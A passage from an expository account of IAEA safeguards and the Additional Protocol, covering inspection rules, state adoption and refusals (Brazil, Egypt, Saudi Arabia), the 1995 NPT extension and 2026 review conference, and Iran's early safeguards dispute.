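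The state draws the boundary of each site, although it must include supporting buildings such as waste stores. It might leave out a workshop across the road. The IAEA can ask what happens in the workshop if it suspects a connection with the site, but its right to enter is weaker there than inside the boundary.

Short-notice inspections would be useless if an inspector had to wait six weeks for a visa, so a state with a protocol must issue one within a month of a request. The visa must be valid for at least a year and allow repeated entry. The state can reject any new inspector, but if it does not object within three months, the inspector is considered accepted. Inspectors in the country may communicate freely with IAEA headquarters in Vienna, by satellite if necessary.

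### Environmental sampling

The surface wipes that exposed North Korea's false declaration are one form of environmental sampling. Nuclear plants shed particles too small to see, and removing the machines doesn't remove all of them. A particle with 60 per cent uranium-235 must have come from an enrichment plant somewhere.

A positive result is easy to misread because a particle can travel on clothes or second-hand equipment, and the amount of material can't be determined from one particle. A clean sample is even weaker evidence, since the inspectors may have wiped the wrong surface or arrived before work began. To protect the host state, the IAEA doesn't tell laboratories where samples came from.

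The protocol treats sampling at one named place differently from sampling across a wide area. In wide-area sampling, inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points to find a nuclear facility whose location they did not know. The IAEA may not request access for this until its Board has approved both the method and the procedures. Governments therefore kept separate control over the one technique that would let inspectors search a whole region without first suspecting a particular building.

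### From a satellite image to a conclusion

To see how the rules work together, suppose a state with an Additional Protocol has a declared enrichment plant. An analyst in Vienna sees a new windowless hall in a commercial satellite image. The hall is 15 km from the plant and has its own electricity substation and rows of cooling units. The state has declared no nuclear work there. Another country has reported exporting centrifuge parts to the state, but inspectors have never seen these parts at the declared plant.

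The IAEA first asks the state what the hall is for and who runs it, which it can do because it suspects a link with the declared plant. It must give the state a chance to explain before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state answers that the hall is a private data centre. A data centre would also need a great deal of power and cooling, which explains the photograph but not the missing parts.

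The IAEA then sends a written request at least 24 hours ahead, stating its reasons and planned activities. The visit must take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Officials may escort the inspectors but must not delay them. Because the hall is undeclared, the inspectors may at first only collect samples. If the samples don't settle the question, they can use radiation detectors and inspect the hall visually.

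At this point the state can ask for managed access to hide information that would help others make weapons, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. In the data centre it might cover screens, switch off equipment or keep the inspectors away from a customer's machines. But the IAEA must still be able to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The state could hardly meet that condition if it barred the inspectors from every room large enough for centrifuges. The inspectors take swipe samples from door frames, ventilation grilles and the floor of the loading bay.

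If the laboratory finds nothing unusual and the state produces the missing centrifuge parts from a warehouse, the IAEA can close the question. It must tell the state the result within 30 days of establishing it. There was probably no enrichment in the hall before the visit, but the findings do not prove that nobody planned any.

If the laboratory finds highly enriched particles, the inspectors return with detectors and ask to inspect the site. The state may blame contaminated equipment, and the inspectors can compare the particles with samples from the plant that supposedly used it. If the explanation fails, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, which has the same powers as it had before the protocol, since the protocol adds no penalty of its own.

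The state could also have refused to open the hall by declaring itself "unable" to. Some reasons would be genuine, such as a constitution that protects private premises, as the American one does through search warrants. The state would then have to offer an alternative, perhaps soil samples from outside the fence. These might contain particles if a plant were running inside, but inspectors would be more likely to find them indoors. The protocol doesn't specify who decides whether a state is really unable, so a determined government could argue about it for weeks. While the question stayed open, the IAEA could withhold the favourable finding that most governments want.

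### Why this is not a right to search anywhere

Under the fourth row of the table, the IAEA can name any location in the country, and the model text makes no exception for military bases. Even so, the protocol gives inspectors much less authority than they had in Iraq after 1991. They must have a question about the state's declaration before they can ask to enter an undeclared building, and the state may offer a substitute.

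Governments wanted these limits. In the Board's debate of May 1997, which the IAEA report reproduces, the Egyptian, Argentine and Tunisian delegates spoke of balancing stronger safeguards against states' sovereign rights. The preamble accordingly requires the IAEA to keep the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum that their purpose allows. It also mentions respect for "the rights of individuals", but the articles deal almost entirely with the rights of states.

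Commercial secrecy caused at least as much worry. South Korea's delegate called confidentiality the most sensitive element of the new measures, because the IAEA would now hold industrial secrets from companies that had never dealt with it before. The protocol requires a "stringent regime" to protect them, including conditions of employment for staff and procedures for investigating leaks. The Board must approve this regime and review it periodically. The delegate accepted that the agency's record had been impeccable so far, but dismissing someone who leaked a centrifuge design would not compensate the government affected.

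The IAEA would have to be selective even without the ban on systematic checking, because it can make only a few visits a year to the average site. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how it chooses. Analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, including routes through hidden plants, and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or more than five years. Shorter routes and more sensitive materials get more attention. The agency looks for the hidden steps through complementary access and by studying trade reports, images and publications in Vienna.

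By mid-2025 the IAEA had prepared or updated such plans for 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits a year stayed the same or fell. The additional information seems to have changed where inspectors look more than how often they visit.

### What the broader conclusion means

Each year the IAEA evaluates what it knows about every state under safeguards. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may be able to reach its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the agency needs both agreements to do this. A comprehensive agreement alone obliges the agency to check for undeclared material but gives it too little information and access to conclude that there is none.

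The wording of the IAEA's conclusions sounds more certain than the evidence behind it. A table published by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, sets out the reasoning for 2024. When the IAEA had found no indication that a state had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities, it concluded that all the state's nuclear material was in peaceful use. When it had not finished looking for undeclared activities, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

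The value of a "no indication" finding depends on how likely the IAEA is to detect a secret programme. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a state has one, and that an evaluation would detect half of such programmes. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.99). If the evaluation would detect nine in ten, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. The true detection rate is unknown, since nobody can count the programmes that inspectors have missed. Such a result should still be more reassuring than the IAEA's findings about Iraq before 1991, when the agency was hardly looking for undeclared plants.

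The broader conclusion covers a past year and doesn't predict what the state will do later. It also doesn't mean that the state is far from being able to build a bomb. Japan has received it every year since 2004 while owning tonnes of separated plutonium. Nor does the conclusion rule out weapon design studies that use no nuclear material.

A state can also lack the conclusion without being accused of anything. The European Union told the Board in June 2026 that the IAEA had again been unable to draw the conclusion for Ukraine because the agency could not verify some material for reasons beyond Ukraine's control. The agency had found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a weapons programme.

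### How many states have joined

Adoption began slowly. Australia's protocol took effect in December 1997, and by the end of 1999 only seven other states had one in force. The 15 countries then in the European Union signed protocols together in September 1998, with Britain and France signing separate versions as nuclear-weapon states, but none of these took effect until 30 April 2004. Most of the growth in adoption came in that year and the decade after it.

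According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force at the end of 2024. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, including Morocco for the first time. For another 61, it concluded only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion for the remaining state, which still had an outdated version of the simplified rules for countries with little nuclear material.

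The Board discussed the report covering 2025 in June 2026. By the European Union's account, the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. The five nuclear-weapon states and India also have protocols, with lighter duties, which brought the total in force at the end of 2025 to 144. Another twelve states had signed protocols but not yet brought them into force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026.

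These totals include many countries where inspectors have little to see. About a hundred states use the simplified rules, more than half of those with comprehensive agreements. A better test is whether countries with real nuclear activities have joined. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) counts 51 such countries with a protocol in force in October 2024, four that had only signed and eight that had not begun negotiating, among them Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. The count is broad, since any nuclear material in a plant or laboratory can qualify a country, but the 51 include Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea, which all had large nuclear industries to open to inspectors and signed without being forced to by an army.

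### Why states joined

Many governments wanted to reassure others. At the Board's meeting in June 2026, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna called Japan a "model state" for safeguards and noted its unbroken run of broader conclusions. Japan's plutonium and its neighbours give it good reason to want outside confirmation that it is not building a bomb. The United Arab Emirates, which has a much newer nuclear industry, also advertises its results. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the country secured the agency's highest level of assurance for a fourth year.

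States could also hope for fewer routine inspections. Canada's delegate argued in 1997 that if a state could show it had no undeclared material, the IAEA should inspect its power reactors less. The Board took note of a scheme along these lines in 2002. Spent reactor fuel was less of a danger if the IAEA was confident that the state had no secret plant for separating plutonium. In an example from Laura Rockwood's article for the Arms Control Association, inspections of a power reactor could fall from four a year to one. By 2024 the scheme covered 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion, so in most of these states, more openness about the country as a whole did lead to some reduction in inspections of its power stations.

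European policy brought in a large group at once. The 13 countries that entered the European Union after the first protocols of 2004 took effect have all joined its common protocol with the IAEA. With the 15 earlier members, they make up 28 of the 144 states, or nearly a fifth. For an applicant, the protocol was a small part of a larger bargain about trade, money and security, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would have accepted for non-proliferation alone.

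The American example may also have helped. President Clinton's administration promised to accept the whole protocol except where it affected activities of direct national security significance, much as Johnson had promised in 1967. The Belgian and Argentine delegates expected this to make the decision easier for other governments. But the American protocol took effect only in January 2009, long after those of Japan, Canada and most of Europe, so any influence on those governments would have come from the promise.

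Suppliers have used their exports as leverage to get states to accept the protocol. Hiroshima Prefecture's (2026) survey of disarmament and non-proliferation lists making the protocol a condition of supply as an appropriate export control. The United States put such a condition in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United Arab Emirates, whose protocol came into force the following year. The Emirates signed both to reassure its neighbours and to buy reactors, and it isn't possible to tell from the date which reason mattered more.

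A few states signed under much heavier pressure. Libya signed in March 2004, three months after it gave up its weapons programme. Iraq signed in 2008, while Security Council restrictions from 1991 were still in force. Iran signed in December 2003, during an investigation of its secret nuclear work, but never ratified the protocol. In these cases the protocol was part of a settlement with stronger powers and lasted only where the government still wanted that settlement.

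These inducements work better on some countries than on others. A country that needs foreign reactors or fuel has to consider its suppliers' demands, and an applicant to the European Union has to accept its rules. Brazil mines and enriches its own uranium, already allows inspections under a comprehensive agreement, and has little to gain by accepting more.

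## Unequal duties and refusals of further inspection, 1995 to 2026

Brazil also refuses the Additional Protocol on principle. Its officials argue that states without nuclear weapons should not accept new inspections while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their bombs. Governments have made this complaint since the 1960s. They lost their best means of pressing it in 1995, when the parties to the NPT made the treaty permanent.

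### How a 25-year treaty became permanent

The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 gave the NPT no end date. Italy and West Germany were among the governments unwilling to bind themselves permanently to rules whose effects they could not foresee. Under the compromise described in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025), a conference would meet twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, and a majority of the parties would decide whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

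The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. Rauf and Johnson (1995) counted 116 governments that spoke in the opening debate. About 80 favoured extending the treaty indefinitely and ten opposed it, seven of them Arab. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, many developing countries feared that an indefinite extension would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons forever without having to account for them. Malaysia's delegate pointed out that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970, and that the other three had grown from 400 to almost 1,200. The totals had been falling since the 1980s but were still higher than when the treaty began.

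Malaysia, Indonesia and a dozen other countries proposed to renew the treaty in rolling periods of 25 years. This would have kept the treaty in force while giving its members a regular legal occasion to judge whether the five nuclear-weapon states were disarming. South Africa had promoted the same idea before the conference. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, South Africa failed to unite the non-aligned countries behind it and came under pressure from the United States and its allies. South Africa then backed an indefinite extension, on condition that the parties also adopted a set of disarmament principles and a stronger system of reviews.

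Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan president of the conference, combined these elements in a package and avoided a vote. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that the conference adopted it on 11 May, after Dhanapala asked for objections and heard none. Several delegates then stated objections. Syria said it could not agree to an extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Malaysia denied that there was any consensus and said a secret ballot would have gone differently.

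It is possible but unlikely that a secret ballot would have defeated the indefinite extension. Canada's proposal for it had 111 sponsors, and a majority of the 179 parties was 90, so at least 22 sponsors would have had to vote against it in secret. Some may have sponsored it under pressure, but that pressure would have had to be very widespread to change the result.

### The promises that went with it

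The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted the extension together with a list of principles and a resolution on the Middle East. The main undertakings have fared unevenly:

| Undertaking in 1995 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests, finished by 1996 | Negotiators finished it on time, but it is not in force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. |
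| Immediate talks on a ban on producing material for bombs | Governments have not begun to negotiate a text. |
| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to cut nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia made deep cuts, but the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. China is building more weapons. |
| New nuclear supplies only for states with safeguards on all their material | The main suppliers exempted India in 2008. |
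| Progress towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction | No such zone exists, and Israel has not joined the NPT. |
| Further steps to assure states without nuclear weapons that nobody will use such weapons against them | No worldwide treaty gives this assurance. |

The world now has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, less than a third of the total Malaysia gave for 1995. The five have therefore disarmed considerably, although the end of the Cold War probably explains more of the reduction than their promises do. They have a much worse record on commitments that would have bound them by law or opened their own plants to inspection.

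Whether the extension depended on these promises is disputed. The 2010 NPT Review Conference called the Middle East resolution part of "the basis on which the Treaty was indefinitely extended". But the extension decision says only that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely", with no clause ending it if the promises are not kept. Non-nuclear-weapon states had given up a legal deadline in return for political commitments. Short of leaving the treaty, they could then press the five nuclear-weapon states mainly by refusing new obligations, and the most important one proposed was the Additional Protocol.

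### India's charge of nuclear apartheid

India never joined the NPT, which recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a bomb before January 1967. It tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and later that year Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an article, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". His argument amounts to saying that the 1967 cutoff is irrelevant to who should have nuclear weapons. If the weapons keep their owners safe, India has at least as good a claim to them as France, since it borders China and Pakistan. If they are too dangerous for any government to own, the five recognized states should give theirs up.

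The treaty is compared to apartheid because a state cannot change its rank by behaving well. A country that has passed every inspection since 1972 is no closer to equal treatment, while any of the five nuclear-weapon states can expand its arsenal and keep its status. Inspection makes this inequality worse, and each improvement in inspection since Iraq has increased it further. Outsiders check whether Germany keeps its promise not to build bombs, but the five judge for themselves whether they are negotiating about disarmament in good faith.

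States that stayed out of the treaty have also done well. Most governments believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, and it has never had to put all its nuclear plants under safeguards. Jordan told the 1995 conference that some of these plants were close to where Jordanians lived. The 2008 exemption let India buy foreign reactors and fuel. In return, India agreed to close one reactor that had made plutonium for its weapons, but it kept its bombs and could make more. Countries that had renounced the bomb to qualify for such trade could reasonably feel that they had given up more than they needed to.

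But South Africa, which had lived under apartheid, backed the treaty's permanent extension a year after its first free election. Black South Africans had never agreed to apartheid and could not opt out of it, whereas India refused the treaty and remained free to build bombs. India's tests also did little to reduce inequality. Pakistan tested its own devices within three weeks, which gave India a declared nuclear rival and left countries without bombs facing seven openly nuclear powers.

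Defenders of the treaty reply that it protects states without nuclear weapons mainly from one another. If Argentina could not be sure about Brazil, it would have to consider building its own bomb, and both countries would be poorer and in more danger. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues in Trust & Verify that inspections benefit every state, not just the West, and that governments act against their own interests when they ask for weaker ones. Malaysia's conduct supports this, since its delegate, after denouncing the extension, said that Malaysia remained committed to the NPT as a check on the spread of nuclear weapons.

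The reply is convincing for South America or Southeast Asia, where no country has a bomb. It is much weaker for a country with a nuclear-armed neighbour, such as India, whose neighbour China has had a bomb since 1964, or Egypt, whose neighbour Israel has probably had one since the late 1960s. Even where the benefit is real, it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, because the five recognised nuclear powers also gain from other countries' restraint and give up less in return.

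### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil's best-known dispute with the IAEA concerned an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. In 2004, as the plant prepared to open, the operators put panels in front of the centrifuges. Brazil said that its navy had developed the design and that inspectors might leak it. The inspectors could measure the uranium going in and coming out, but they could not see the number or size of the centrifuges. Seeing the centrifuges would have helped them estimate what the plant could produce, and might also have shown whether Brazil had bought any of the design on the black market, as some critics suspected.

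Measuring the uranium that enters and leaves a plant is enough only if the plant has no hidden connections, which an operator could use to feed undeclared uranium through the centrifuges between visits and remove the product. Late in 2004, Brazil and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed that inspectors would see more of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, while the machines stayed covered. Brazil had relied on a rule in the 1971 model safeguards agreement that lets a state treat a secret process as a closed box. West Germany and Japan had wanted such protection for the same commercial reasons, and few people took this as a sign that they were building bombs.

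Brazil also points to its arrangement with Argentina. Both countries enriched uranium outside safeguards in the 1980s, and in 1990 Brazil's president ceremonially closed a shaft suitable for a nuclear test at an air force site. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries under an agreement with them and ABACC.

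Each government thus has its own experts inside the plants of the country it once had most reason to fear. This makes these inspections easier to accept than a visit from an agency in which the nuclear-weapon states have great influence. But mutual inspection doesn't replace the Additional Protocol. Hibbs (2012) points out in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* that ABACC has no short-notice inspections of the kind the protocol allows. Hibbs reports that Argentine officials privately told foreign colleagues that Brazil's resistance to the protocol troubled them. They trusted Brazil's democracy but would have preferred the extra assurance. Still, Argentina was unlikely to sign before Brazil did.

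Brazil's 2008 defence strategy rules out accepting new nuclear restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states have made progress on disarmament. Brazil loses very little by this position. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell most of the world's nuclear equipment, made the Additional Protocol a condition for exports of enrichment and plutonium-separation technology. After objections, chiefly from Brazil, the group accepted a regional inspectorate as an alternative.

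### Egypt

Egypt's diplomats have often said that they will accept no further inspections until Israel gives up its nuclear weapons, though some foreign diplomats told Hibbs that Egypt opposed any new checks in principle. Egypt's refusal to sign a protocol is unlikely to make Israel disarm, and it leaves Egypt's other neighbours knowing less than they could about its nuclear activities. Still, if Egypt signed, it would lose one of its few ways of reminding other governments about the promise of 1995.

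Unlike Brazil, Egypt has a documented history of breaking the reporting rules. In 2004 and 2005 the IAEA found that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material and small experiments, most of them many years old. The agency found no sign of a weapons programme, and the Board did not report Egypt to the Security Council.

Carlson complained in 2011 that some leading suppliers were thinking of selling reactors to states that openly refused the protocol, and gave Egypt as the example. Russia has since begun building four large power reactors on Egypt's Mediterranean coast, and Egypt still has no protocol. Suppliers could have insisted on one, but each would have risked losing the contract to a competitor.

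### Saudi Arabia and the American agreement of 2026

Saudi Arabia tested whether the United States would insist on further inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* records that Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009. Simplified rules for countries with little nuclear material suspended most of its inspection duties until 2024, when it gave up those rules after finishing a small research reactor that still had no fuel. It has never concluded an Additional Protocol.

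Earlier American administrations asked Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol and give up enrichment, and talks stalled on both points for more than a decade. In November 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that it would require neither. Energy ministers signed the new agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars.

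Instead of the protocol, the two countries agreed on a special set of IAEA inspections. The notice periods are the same as the protocol's, but the terms apply only to "covered sites", where the work with the United States takes place. Such terms would not have covered Iraq's enrichment plants. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that this limit defeats the protocol's purpose.

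The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, disagreed, as Murphy (2026) reported in November in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. Grossi has reason to welcome any access beyond the basic agreement, and the new terms do improve on it. They are satisfactory for checking the American-supplied plants, but much less so for finding a plant elsewhere in the country.

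Enrichment makes this gap more serious. The agreement provides for a two-year study of whether a Saudi enrichment plant would be commercially worthwhile, and allows for enrichment up to 20 per cent. If no uranium-235 is lost, enriching 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to that level means removing about 965 of them, and reaching 90 per cent then means removing only about 27 more. One option is for Americans to build and run the plant and keep Saudi staff away from the machines. Davenport (2026) doubts that they could prevent all the knowledge from leaking (*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). If the study concludes that enrichment is not worthwhile, Saudi Arabia will reportedly be free to pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

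On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 to reject an attempt to block the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal* (2026). The agreement was due to take effect on 14 December, but it cannot operate until the two governments exchange diplomatic notes. The White House also insists that Saudi Arabia first establish relations with Israel, a condition not in the text. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) adds that the Democratic majorities elected in November could make the agreement harder to carry out.

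Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked for a ban on enrichment in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. In December 2026 he defended the agreement, arguing that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China. The same competition between suppliers helped Egypt. The Saudi agreement is also awkward for the United Arab Emirates, which accepted the protocol and renounced enrichment in 2009. Its own agreement with Washington lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones.

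### Refusal and evidence of cheating

Carlson warned that other governments would conclude that states refusing the protocol "are worried about what the IAEA will find". In some cases they would be right. Syria, which refused the protocol, had secretly built a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But there is no public evidence that Brazil or Argentina has worked on a bomb since joining the NPT. The Arms Control Association, which strongly opposes the Saudi agreement, says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken the treaty. The press has reported an undeclared site and a uranium mill there, but the Saudi government denied the report about the mill and declined to comment on the site.

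Saudi Arabia is more worrying than Brazil because its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". His statement is about what Saudi Arabia might do and isn't evidence that it has done anything, so an inspector can't refute it by finding that all the declared material is in place.

Signing the protocol also doesn't show that a government has always been honest. South Korea denied for nearly ten years that it had carried out secret nuclear experiments, and turned down an informal request to see the laser equipment involved. Its protocol took effect in February 2004, and within about six months the IAEA reported that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it. The quantities were small, and the Board took no further action. Canada and Sweden reported old activities because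 they expected inspectors to look for them. In these countries, the protocol mainly brought out information that would have stayed hidden if they had refused it.

Refusal therefore justifies doubt but not a finding of guilt. States with something to hide will usually refuse, but so will states that resent the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, distrust the inspectors or want something in exchange. The IAEA sensibly withholds its broader conclusion from all of them, letting other governments know that it is uncertain without accusing anyone.

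Carlson goes further, arguing that the protocol was never really optional. In the NPT, states accept "the Agency's safeguards system", which Carlson contends now includes the protocol because most countries with significant nuclear activities have signed it. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's decision to offer the protocol as a voluntary agreement. The 2010 review conference also called signing it "the sovereign decision of any State". If widespread acceptance could turn a voluntary measure into a duty, governments would have good reason to refuse the next one at the start.

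### The dispute over who decides, 2012 to 2014

Even states that accept the same rules don't all receive the same inspections. The IAEA once planned inspections plant by plant, so similar reactors got similar numbers of visits. Much of its effort went to Canada, Germany and Japan because they had many plants, whether or not anyone suspected those countries. From 2005 the agency used the term "state-level concept" for planning inspections based on everything it knew about a country. In 2010 it announced that it would extend this approach to all states.

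Russia challenged the approach at the IAEA's General Conference in 2012, and other countries shared some of its concerns. They asked what information the agency would use, whether its staff would make political judgements about countries, and why the staff could adopt the approach without the members' approval. Laura Rockwood's article for the Arms Control Association describes the tone of the questions as suspicious, and notes that Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and had earlier supported stronger inspections. Russia's motives may have had more to do with its relations with the West than with safeguards.

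The questions were still good ones. Some of the IAEA's information comes from national intelligence services, and only a few countries have large ones. A government could face closer inspection because of a rival's report that it was not allowed to see. But equal inspections would be unfair if they ignored obvious differences in risk. Hans Blix compared inspectors who looked only at declared plants to someone who searches for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

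Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, sent the Board an eleven-page explanation in August 2013, but it did not satisfy the critics. A longer document in 2014 listed the factors that staff would consider, such as a country's nuclear industry, its type of safeguards agreement and how well it had co-operated. The agency also assured members that the approach gave it no new rights and placed no new duties on them. The Board took note of the document that September, neither approving nor rejecting it, and the IAEA continued to extend the approach.

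Members had obtained an explanation and some limits, but no power to approve the inspection plan for each country. That was probably the best available outcome, because a Board that voted on how closely to inspect each state would have been far more political than the staff. But "how well it has co-operated" remains a matter of judgement, and a state that thinks the agency has misjudged it can appeal only to the same Board.

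### The review conference of 2026

The parties review the NPT about every five years and traditionally adopt a final document by consensus. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia blocked it over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station its troops had occupied. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without a document, the first time three conferences in a row had failed to adopt one.

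The immediate dispute was about Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft included a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping the statement, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese president of the conference, decided not to put the text forward, so no government had to block it in public.

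The delegates disagreed about who was to blame. The American representative said Iran had held the other members hostage, while Iran accused two nuclear-armed states of attacking it and then using the conference to distort the facts. Viet said that no single country had blocked agreement and that several passages were still in dispute, though the one on Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also treats Iran as the main cause, but says that success was doubtful even without it, given the arguments over North Korea and Ukraine.

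The five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to weaken the text on disarmament, although they agreed on little else. The draft lost its criticism of growing arsenals and its call for a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It also lost the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean these states may keep their nuclear weapons indefinitely. China's delegate had given much the same assurance in 1995, minutes after the treaty became permanent.

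Elbahtimy (2026), who observed the conference, suggests in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that these deletions affected the outcome. Many of the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the draft, so few fought to save it. The five's weakening of the disarmament text left the other members with little reason to press Washington or Tehran, though it did not cause the final deadlock over Iran.

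The failure did not cancel any inspections, because the IAEA works under separate agreements that remain in force. Elbahtimy argues that it still did harm, because a treaty depends on its members' continued acceptance as well as its text. Countries that feel cheated can raise their complaints at preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030, but these meetings only make recommendations to the next review conference, in 2031.

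### Whether the inspections are legitimate

An institution can be useful without having any right to be obeyed. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane address this problem in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), where they distinguish legitimacy from justice. They argue that people who supported only perfectly just institutions would have none to support, so they need a lower standard for deciding which ones deserve their co-operation.

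Buchanan and Keohane do not think the consent of states is enough. Many governments don't represent their people, and a weak state may sign because being left out would do it too much harm. They give more weight to the continuing consent of democracies, and add three tests. An institution must not violate basic human rights, must provide benefits people could not otherwise get, and must act broadly in line with its stated aims and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough information to criticise it and a way to get its terms changed.

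The IAEA does fairly well by these standards. Most democracies have accepted the Additional Protocol, and those that declined it, such as Brazil and Argentina, have not had to submit. Because the agency respects consent, it has the least access in some of the countries where more would be useful. Its conduct largely matches its stated purpose, and members were able to demand reasons and get them in the argument over the state-level concept. The most uncertain test is whether the agency provides a benefit, which depends on how many bombs inspections have prevented.

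The NPT as a whole does worse on this account of legitimacy. Unequal treatment alone would not make it illegitimate, since an unjust arrangement may still be the best that governments can achieve. It is more damaging that the five nuclear-weapon states have fallen short of their promises and that the reviews meant to correct this have failed. A non-nuclear-weapon state therefore has good reason to keep admitting inspectors, since it learns something about its neighbours from the inspection system, but it can reasonably complain when the five ask it to accept more inspection.

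## Iran from voluntary access to barred inspectors, 2002 to 2026

From 2016 to 2021 Iran accepted closer monitoring of its nuclear industry than any other country that had not first lost a war. By November 2026 it was keeping inspectors out of every nuclear plant that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA did not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974, so it was obliged to allow routine inspections throughout. Whether it allowed more depended largely on what it received in return.

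### The discovery of Natanz

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant near Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors need. Building Natanz without telling the IAEA was probably lawful, because under the rule Iran then followed, a state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors who visited Natanz in February 2003 saw more than a hundred finished centrifuges and doubted that Iran could have developed them without testing them on uranium.

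Iran said it had done no such tests. The inspectors asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, but Iran put them off until August and rebuilt part of the interior before they came. The samples still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. It had also imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it. The tests and the unreported import both breached its safeguards agreement, regardless of the programme's purpose.

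Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had enriched uranium to a higher level than it admitted. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. When Pakistan let the IAEA test similar parts in 2005, the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

In October 2003, Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol in return for help keeping its case away from the Security Council. American troops were also across the border in Iraq. Iran signed the protocol in December and applied it at once, but never ratified it. Over the next two years it let inspectors visit places beyond its declared plants, including Parchin, a military site for explosives.

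The arrangement failed because the Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment permanently, while Iran wanted them to accept its enrichment. Iran restarted part of its uranium work in August 2005, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran stopped applying the protocol that month and didn't have to give notice, because it had never brought the protocol into force. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

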